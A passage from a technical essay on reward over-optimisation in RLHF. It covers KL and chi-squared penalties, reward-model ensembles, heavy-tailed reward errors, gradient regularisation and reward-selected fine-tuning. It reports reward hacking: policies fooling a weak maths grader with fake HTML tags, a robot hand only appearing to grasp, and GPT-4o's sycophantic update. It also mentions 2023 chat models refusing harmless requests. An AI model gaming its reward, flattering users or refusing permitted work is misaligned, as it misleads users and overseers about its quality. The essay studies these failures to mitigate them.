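The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a more capable policy doesn't necessarily exploit its reward model more. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, both small by current standards, and warned that a policy capable of deliberately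 manipulating its reward model might not follow these trends.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Outputs with a proxy score of 2 then have an average gold score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. The proxy score is twice the average gold score, but the average gold score still rises as the proxy score does.

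Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the proxy may learn that longer is always better. This does no harm until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data. Rewarding a misleading feature such as length can therefore lead the policy towards unfamiliar outputs.

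Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should then help, because they bring the new outputs into the training data. Suppose that a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy for each. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding them up gives

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented RL example, using four rounds instead of one would raise the gold score at d = 4 from 1.01 to 2.40. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances add up to d. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

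### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran their main RL experiments without a drift penalty because they found it no better than stopping training early. They tested this by varying the penalty's coefficient, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger coefficient made the policy settle closer to the initial model, but its gold score there was the same as that of an unpenalised policy at the same KL divergence. The penalised policies had higher proxy scores at a given divergence, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

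On this evidence, the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model, but it doesn't steer the policy towards better outputs along the way. It is still useful because a penalised run can settle at a moderate distance from the initial model without anyone having to decide when to stop it.

The result comes from a single setting, and Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings developers choose in advance. PPO also makes the result harder to interpret, because it limits each update, which already slows drift from the initial model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and the team didn't know why. Lambert contradicts their main finding, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but he gives no measurement in support. The experiment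 deserves more weight than his claim, although it doesn't rule out that some penalty could improve the trade-off.

### Using several reward models

Reward models trained on the same data are likely to give similar scores to familiar outputs and different scores to unfamiliar ones, where they have to extrapolate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this disagreement as a sign that a score might be unreliable. They rebuilt the gold-model experiment with openly available models, including a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score. In many of their runs, they also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

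They then trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. To combine the scores, they tried taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The following invented scores show the difference:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
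| Sound | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Exploit | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 4.8 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

One badly mistaken proxy is enough to put the exploit ahead on the mean. The other two rules favour the sound answer.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule, but did see it under the mean when the labels were noisy. In RL without a drift penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A worse reward needed a larger penalty. With a single proxy and noisy labels, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

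The same experiments give direct evidence that training exploits a reward model's mistakes. As the policy trained on the mean score of five proxies with noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, which means the policy was moving towards outputs on which the proxies disagreed. When the reward included a deduction for variance, the variance rose by only about 20%.

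When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with RL against a single proxy correctly named Seattle–Tacoma, then repeated in slightly different words that it was "a major hub for a variety of airlines" and a popular destination. Coste and colleagues concluded that the proxy had learned to favour long answers regardless of content. The policies trained under the cautious rules repeated themselves less but still made things up. One placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is much closer and to the south.

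An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. These five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons had a bias, all five proxies could learn it, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the learned reward was accurate.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

Experiments with a gold model measure how far a proxy departs from that model, not how far either departs from human judgement. Gao and colleagues give an example in which best-of-n answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, so here the proxy was wrong and the gold model was right. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and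 its gold score of 0.55 made it better than the correct answer by the experiment's definition of true reward.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Labels can fail to reflect what people want, for instance when labellers choose an output that only appears to do the job. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. They also note that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may imitate a gold model more easily than it would a group of people.

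Some evidence does come from human comparisons. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a dataset of these comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and used RL to train a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This shows that the policy was exploiting errors specific to one half of the data, since exploiting a bias common to both halves would have raised both scores.

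ChatGPT later showed what such a bias might look like. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. Lambert recounts that when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

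OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later reported, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

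OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that each of the changes, not just the ratings, may have played a part. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no curve of learned reward against human judgement, so the episode fits the pattern of over-optimisation but is not a measurement of it. Lambert is similarly cautious about chat models from 2023 that refused harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a Linux process. He considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for behaviour that also depended on the developers' choice of data.

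Most of the usual warning signs were missing. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to release the update. If the true reward had been users' immediate approval, the update might have counted as a success. A gold reward model trained on the same kind of approval would probably have given it a high score too.

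OpenAI didn't say in either post how strongly training had penalised drift. Even a policy that stayed fairly close to its initial model could have become this agreeable, because flattery is ordinary, fluent text that a chat model already sometimes produces.

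## How far staying close protects against a wrong reward

A drift penalty protects against reward errors only if the learned reward is more reliable near the initial model than far from it. The common explanation assumes that the reward model should be about right on outputs that the initial model is likely to produce. This is plausible because the outputs used to train reward models usually come from the initial model or a closely related one.

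Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this assumption into a definition. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the initial model. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because commutes are usually shorter when ordinary traffic moves faster. The definition doesn't limit how wrong the proxy can be in situations that the base policy rarely reaches.

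A high correlation by itself therefore protects only weakly. In the three-answer example, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.94 under the initial model, yet the policy that maximises the learned reward gives the junk answer every time. Whether a penalty prevents this depends on how much a rare answer can raise the expected learned reward for a given amount of drift.

### Errors with heavy tails

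In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly extreme values become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

They prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the initial model. For any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To build one, pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Keep their relative proportions, and scale down everything else to make room. These outputs score at least t and now appear c/t of the time, so they add at least about c to the average. If the initial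 model produced them with probability p(t), the divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / p(t) )

The share c/t shrinks as t grows, while the logarithm grows because such outputs were rarer to begin with. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product of the share and the logarithm goes to zero. The table gives the divergence for c = 10 and three invented reward distributions: a power law with p(t) = 1/t³, an exponential with p(t) = e^(−t), and a standard normal.

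| Scores above | Share of outputs | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

Every policy in the table gains at least about 10 points of learned reward. With the power law, the KL divergence from the initial model needed for that gain falls towards zero as the gain comes from rarer and more extreme outputs. A policy that produced outputs scoring above 10,000 one time in a hundred would gain 100 points with a divergence of only 0.22 nats. The earlier formula for the best penalised policy does not apply here, because Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the initial model's outputs, and that average is infinite at every β for a heavy-tailed reward.

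This does not raise the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the initial model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The accompanying post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that the failure would be hard to notice. The policy in the last row behaves like the initial model 999 times out of 1,000, so a tester who read a few dozen outputs would probably find nothing wrong.

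### When the tails are light

The opposite result holds if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the true reward also has no upper limit, the best penalised policy can earn as much true reward as desired when β is small enough. The earlier example of a gold score with independent, normally distributed noise meets these conditions. If the score and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the best penalised policy raises the true reward by 1/β, with a KL divergence of 1/β² nats from the initial model, so weakening the penalty never lowers the true reward.

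Independence matters a great deal here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, so the learned reward is unbiased, but only outputs of middling quality have any error at all. The true reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with lucky errors. However hard a developer selects for the learned reward, the true reward levels off. (They put the limit at 0, but it works out at 1, because outputs near the top of the middling range need the least luck.)

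To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat generated. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

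Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.2, but Llama 2-chat gave it a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would drift by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same drift, a policy could gain far more by producing only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the initial model's ordinary outputs. These exploits scored too low and were too unlikely to get around the penalty, although a stronger search might find better ones.

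If rewards are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must have caused the drop in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because error and quality are not independent, so outputs with large errors may also have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. The length bias in the previous section fits their explanation, since the outputs that the proxy overrated most were also long and repetitive.

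Heavy tails are more likely when the reward comes from the outside world. The post mentions financial returns, flaws in physics simulators that produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and judges that a policy could manipulate into giving an enormous score. Even then, the theorem shows only that harmful policies with low divergence exist. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. They worry more about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy already at the target can raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by making its ordinary outputs worse.

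Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the problem. If every score lies between −1 and 1, a drift of 0.02 nats can't change the average score by more than 0.2, whatever the errors are. But limits can introduce a new error. If a trading system's reward stops rising beyond a certain profit and stops falling beyond a certain loss, the system has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses.

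### A penalty that charges more for rare outputs

Another remedy is to change the measure of drift. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to stop a policy from overfitting to an inaccurate reward. They recommend the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(policy‖initial) = ½ Σ π₀(y) ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )²

KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, while chi-squared depends on the ratio itself. The two differ little for common outputs but greatly for rare ones.

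| Output | Initial share | New share | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 30% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Rare exploit | One in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| Rarer exploit | One in a trillion | 1% | 0.22 | 50 million |

Making an exploit a million times rarer in the initial model adds only 0.14 nats to the KL penalty, but it multiplies the chi-squared penalty by a million. If rewards span a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Huang and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. With R = 3 and β = 0.25, the limits are about 163,000 and 13.

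Applied to the three answers from earlier, a pure chi-squared penalty gives these policies:

| β | Good | Dull | Junk | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.487 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.718 | 0.275 | 0.006 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.977 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.797 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.39 |

With the chi-squared penalty, the true reward reaches 0.97, whereas with a KL penalty of any strength it could not exceed about 0.55. The chi-squared penalty lets the policy replace the dull answer with the good one, which was already common, before the junk answer becomes frequent. If β is small enough, the policy still ends up favoring the junk answer. The advantage depends entirely on the junk answer being rare. In the first table, the two penalties for flattery are almost the same.

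Laidlaw and colleagues arrive at chi-squared from their correlation definition. They prove that the learned reward, minus a chi-squared term, gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. A simple version of the argument starts by scaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the initial model. If their correlation is ρ, then

learned reward = ρ × true reward + √(1 − ρ²) × e

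where e is a leftover error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of e above √(2χ²). It follows that

gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in learned reward − √(1 − ρ²) × √(2χ²) ] / ρ

For the chi-squared policy at β = 0.3, the formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.80, and the policy actually earns 0.97. For a policy that always gives the junk answer, the penalty term is larger than the gain in learned reward, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. KL can't replace chi-squared in this argument because a correlation limits only the variance of the error, and an error with finite variance can still be heavy-tailed, like the power law above.

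Huang and colleagues built their version into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They replace DPO's log z, where z is the probability ratio, with z + log z. They prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. They measure coverage by the average probability ratio over a policy's own outputs, which equals 1 + 2χ². This average is 1 for the initial model and about 101 for a policy that uses the one-in-a-million exploit 1% of the time, so judging that policy equally well would take about a hundred times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that labellers' choices reflect the true reward apart from random variation, so the guarantee offers no protection against a bias that labellers share.

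The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty compares how often the policies reach each combination of situation and action. In a traffic simulator, a small change in driving can lead to very unusual traffic, but a penalty based only on actions may barely increase. They tested their approach in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. Their penalty gave a higher true reward than the usual one in every environment. Chi-squared was also less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient and often reached a higher true reward.

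### Marking out where the reward model has data

All these penalties measure distance from the initial model, although the aim is to stay in the region where the reward model is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to identify that region directly. They give the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token that this predictor rules out at that point.

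They first checked whether the proxy reward model was less accurate on unsupported responses. They paired responses from RL training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, then compared the proxy's choices with those of a gold model. The two agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. This is good evidence that reward models fail on unfamiliar text, but the proxy was also wrong about a quarter of the time on familiar text.

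Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) changes the value function, which is PPO's estimate of the reward to expect from a partly written response. BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves the values of supported tokens alone. The policy can then move far from the initial model without penalty, as long as it produces the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

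Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. A gold model based on Llama3-8B had labelled the 30,000 comparisons used to train the proxies. They compared BSPO with five alternatives: PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, a version of PPO that holds the proxy reward below a chosen level, and two cautious ways of combining four reward models. Most of the alternatives over-optimised. Under BSPO, the gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and finished highest. It was still rising at KL divergences larger than those where the gold reward began to fall in the KL-penalised runs.

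So an output's distance from the initial model doesn't always show how reliable its reward is. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation also kept the policy away from better outputs that the reward model could have scored correctly. But BSPO doesn't penalise flattery if the reward model learned to overrate it from training data, because flattery then counts as supported text. Dai and colleagues say that their method assumes a well-trained reward model. They also warn that there may be no supported response for a prompt unlike any in the reward model's data.

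### Resetting the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for reliable rewards differently. They argue that exploits are often found at sharp peaks of the learned reward, where a small change in an answer changes its score a lot. An answer's true quality should change more gradually, so a sharp peak suggests an error in the learned reward.

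One way to avoid such peaks is to reset the reference model, replacing it with the current policy at regular intervals while keeping the KL penalty. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), so the best policy after four rounds is the same as after one round with β/4. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, resets did much better than any fixed β they tried.

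They tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. The baseline was GRPO with a fixed KL penalty. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that compares each output's score with the average for several outputs to the same prompt. The figures show how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | After SFT | Fixed KL penalty | With resets |
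|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by what happens late in each round. Once the reward stops rising, further training shrinks the gradient and moves the policy to a flatter part of the reward, where they found the reward model was more accurate. The next round starts from there. How much a policy exploits the reward therefore depends on the path it takes as well as how far it moves. This doesn't fit well with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty amounts to early stopping, unless that finding is specific to a fixed reference model.

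Gradient regularisation optimises for flatness directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective. Training then favours policies whose expected reward barely changes when the parameters change slightly. To estimate the effect of this term, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

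The team compared the methods on general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano provided both the training preferences and the final judgements. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the win rate against reference answers was 44.2% with no regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. For the two smaller models, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by less than two points.

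The differences were larger on school mathematics problems when a weak language model graded the answers. The grader had the correct answer but was easy to fool, and unregularised policies learned to do this by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The table shows the policies' actual accuracy on test problems.

| Policy | Before RL | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
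|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger policy improved substantially with the KL penalty instead of collapsing, so the penalty clearly protected against this exploit. However, the policy improved by 12 points less than it did with gradient regularisation. When the researchers replaced the grader with fixed rules for correctness and format, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%.

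The theory behind these results is weaker evidence than the experiments. It assumes that outputs vary continuously, which text doesn't, and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar outputs, but a single wrong digit can ruin a mathematical answer. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could lead a policy towards an error that is broad and flat. They saw no such case, but a general preference for flattery might be one, since a reply can flatter in many slightly different ways and score well each time.

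### Which errors a KL penalty contains

Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of output and scores everything else equally. The formula for the penalised optimum shows how that output's share under the best policy depends on how common it is under the initial model and how much the reward model overrates it. The last three columns give this share for each β.

| Error | Initial share | Overrated by | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
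|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and mild | One in a million | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.005% |
| Rare and severe | One in a million | 5 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Common and mild | 30% | 1 | 54% | 76% | 96% |

At every strength in the table, a KL penalty keeps the rare, mild error from taking over, but it only delays the severe one. The severe error goes from negligible to nearly universal when the penalty's strength, β, falls from 1 to 0.25. An exploit that starts with probability p and scores Δ points higher than other responses takes over when β drops below roughly Δ / log(1/p). This threshold is 0.36 for the severe error and 0.07 for the mild one. A developer who doesn't know the reward model's worst error can't calculate the threshold and has to watch for the true reward to stop rising.

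Even a strong penalty does not prevent the common error. At β = 1, flattery rises from 30% to 54% of replies with a KL divergence of only 0.12 nats. The premise is false here because the reward model is wrong about outputs that the initial model already produces often. Chi-squared penalties and BSPO don't help either, since both act on unusual text, so only a more accurate reward would fix this error. The KL penalty fails on heavy-tailed errors for a different reason. The outputs are rare, but their scores are so extreme that no β is large enough to contain them. A cap on the reward can limit these errors, as can a chi-squared penalty if their variance is finite.

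## Supervised fine-tuning on outputs chosen by a reward model

Most of the policies that exploited a learned reward in these experiments were trained with RL, so the exploitation could come from RL or from the reward model. Developers can test which by keeping the reward model but training with the SFT loss. In this method, called reward-selected SFT, the model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training either uses only the best outputs or weights each output according to its score. If RL itself caused the exploitation, reward-selected SFT should be about as safe as SFT on human demonstrations.

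### Fixed samples and fresh samples

Reward-weighted SFT minimises −r(x, y) log π(y | x), averaged over outputs from the initial model, so each step follows the policy-gradient formula used in RL. On the first step, the two methods make the same update on average because the policy is still the initial model. They differ only after that, when RL draws new samples from the updated policy and SFT keeps using the old ones.

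In the three-answer example, the reward model gives the good answer 1, the dull answer 0 and the rare junk answer 3. If the weights equal these scores, the best policy gives the answers in proportion to 0.3 × 1, 0.699 × 0 and 0.001 × 3, which comes to 99% good and 1% junk. Further passes through the same samples only bring the policy closer to those shares, so a weight of 3 can triple the junk answer's frequency relative to the good answer only once.

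Now suppose the developer draws new samples from the trained model, weights them by the same scores and trains again. Each round triples the ratio of junk to good answers.

| Rounds | Good | Junk | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.787 | 0.213 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 1.90 | −0.34 |
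| 6 | 0.292 | 0.708 | 2.42 | −1.13 |

After six rounds the model gives the junk answer 71% of the time, although every update used a supervised loss. The learned reward rises throughout, while the true reward falls after the first round.

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove the general rule behind this table. If w(y) is the weight on an output, the policy after N rounds gives it a probability proportional to

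π₀(y) × w(y)ᴺ

As N grows, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring output, as it does under RL without a penalty. With fixed samples, N stays at 1 no matter how long training lasts.

When the weight is e^r, the formula becomes π₀(y) e^(Nr), which is the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/N. One round gives the policy for β = 1, with 1.3% junk, and four rounds give the policy for β = 0.25, with 90% junk. Stopping after a round or two thus has the same effect as a fairly strong drift penalty.

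The proof assumes that the model learns the weighted distribution perfectly before the next round. In practice, developers often take only a few small training steps between sets of samples, so two methods with the same number of rounds can apply very different amounts of selection.

### How far choosing the best output moves a policy

Keeping only the best of n samples moves the policy by a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula has a short derivation, and Gao and colleagues used it for their best-of-n curve.

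Let u be the share of the initial model's outputs that score lower than a given output. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples lands near a given u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies an output's probability by that factor. The KL divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen outputs. The average of log u over these outputs is −1/n, which gives

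KL(policy‖initial) = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The average of log u over the initial model's own outputs is −1 instead, so the divergence in the other order is n − 1 − log n. The next table gives both divergences and the effect on the three-answer example.

| n | KL(policy‖initial) | KL(initial‖policy) | Junk | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.4% | 0.75 |
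| 16 | 1.84 | 12.23 | 1.6% | 0.95 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.84 | 6.2% | 0.81 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 4,087 | 98.3% | −1.95 |

One round of best-of-n is a mild change as measured by the KL divergence of the new model from the initial one, which is about 3 nats even with 64 samples per prompt. The KL divergence in the opposite direction grows much faster with the number of samples because selection almost eliminates the initial model's low-scoring outputs.

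Repeated selection compounds, because the best of four outputs that were each already the best of four is the best of 16. If the model fully learns to reproduce the chosen outputs, k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵏ. Six rounds of best-of-4 then amount to choosing from 4,096 samples, which is enough to fill the three-answer policy with junk, even though the developer never draws more than four samples at a time.

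The two formulas are exact only when ties are so rare that they don't matter, as with long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly lists them as upper bounds. In the three-answer example many samples are identical, and the true divergence for n = 16 is 1.19 nats instead of 1.84. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound that takes account of the chosen output's initial probability p:

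log( (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p )

If the initial model gives an answer half the time, selection can at most double that answer's frequency. Choosing it therefore adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the initial model, however many samples the developer draws.

### The same penalty under both methods

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) directly compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by using each to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to recover images from noisy copies and generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. The learned reward came from ImageReward, a model that predicts how people judge an image and its text prompt.

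Reward-weighted SFT used 20,000 images generated by the initial model and weighted each image's loss by its reward model score. RL used the same number of images, which the policy generated as it learned. Both methods included a drift penalty. The researchers fine-tuned on one prompt at a time, using four prompts such as "Four wolves in the park".

Both methods raised the reward, but RL raised it more. Eight people compared images from the two methods, and on average they preferred the RL images for visual quality and match to the prompt. The SFT model often produced oversaturated colours. An automatic scorer of visual appeal sometimes rated the SFT model's images below those of the initial model, even though the SFT loss included a penalty.

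The SFT model's images earned a lower learned reward than the RL images, so successful reward exploitation does not explain their poor quality. Fan, Watkins and colleagues blame the fixed set of model-generated images. This is plausible because, with 8,000 steps and 128 images per step, the model trained on each of the 20,000 images about 51 times and could easily have learned the flaws in its own earlier output.

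Their SFT penalty came in two versions. Let x₀ be a generated image, xₜ a noisy copy of it, f(xₜ) the policy's attempt to recover the image and f₀(xₜ) the initial model's attempt. Apart from a factor that depends on the noise level, the losses are

KL-D: (r + γ) × ‖x₀ − f(xₜ)‖²

KL-O: r × ‖x₀ − f(xₜ)‖² + γ × ‖f₀(xₜ) − f(xₜ)‖²

KL-D adds a constant γ to every image's weight. This makes the weights more even, so the policy stays closer to the distribution that produced the images. KL-O keeps the reward weights unchanged and pulls the policy's output towards the initial model's output for the same noisy image.

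In the three-answer example, KL-D with γ = 2 changes the weights from 1, 0 and 3 to 3, 2 and 5. After one round, 39% of answers are good, 61% are dull and 0.2% are junk. The penalty cuts the junk answer's share to about a fifth of what it would be without the penalty, but the true reward falls from 0.97 to 0.39 because the dull answer is no longer eliminated.

Adding a constant to the weights has another weakness: if the developer draws fresh samples each round, it pulls the policy towards its latest version, not towards the initial model. With γ = 2, junk reaches 6% after six rounds and 60% after twelve.

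KL-D is also equivalent to moving the zero point of the reward. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so anyone who uses its scores as weights has already chosen some amount of this regularisation, perhaps without noticing. Under RL, moving the zero point does not change which policy maximises the expected reward.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues trained models with and without the penalty on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Under RL, the penalised model scored high on both ImageReward and visual appeal, while the unpenalised one could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Under SFT, KL-O improved visual appeal but generally lowered the ImageReward score.

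The researchers also tried four values of γ from 0.1 to 5. KL-D improved visual appeal only slightly, even at the largest value, and tended to lower the reward. With a large γ, KL-O did more to correct the faults in the images but reduced the reward considerably. None of the SFT settings matched the penalised RL model on both scores.

Their explanation is that the RL penalty applies to new images at every update, so it covers whatever the policy has newly started to produce. The SFT penalty applies only to a fixed dataset that contains none of these new images, so it can't penalize them. RL can also benefit from the reward model's scores for images unlike any that the initial model would have made.

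This explanation is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. The RL penalty was based on KL(policy‖initial) and the SFT penalty on KL(initial‖policy), so the methods differed in the direction of the penalty as well as the source of the images. The test was also very small, with one prompt and averages over 50 images per model. The prompt was about colour, and ImageReward agreed with human judgements on 86% of comparisons for colour prompts, against 65% for complex prompts. A less accurate reward might have given a different result.

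### Later work on image models

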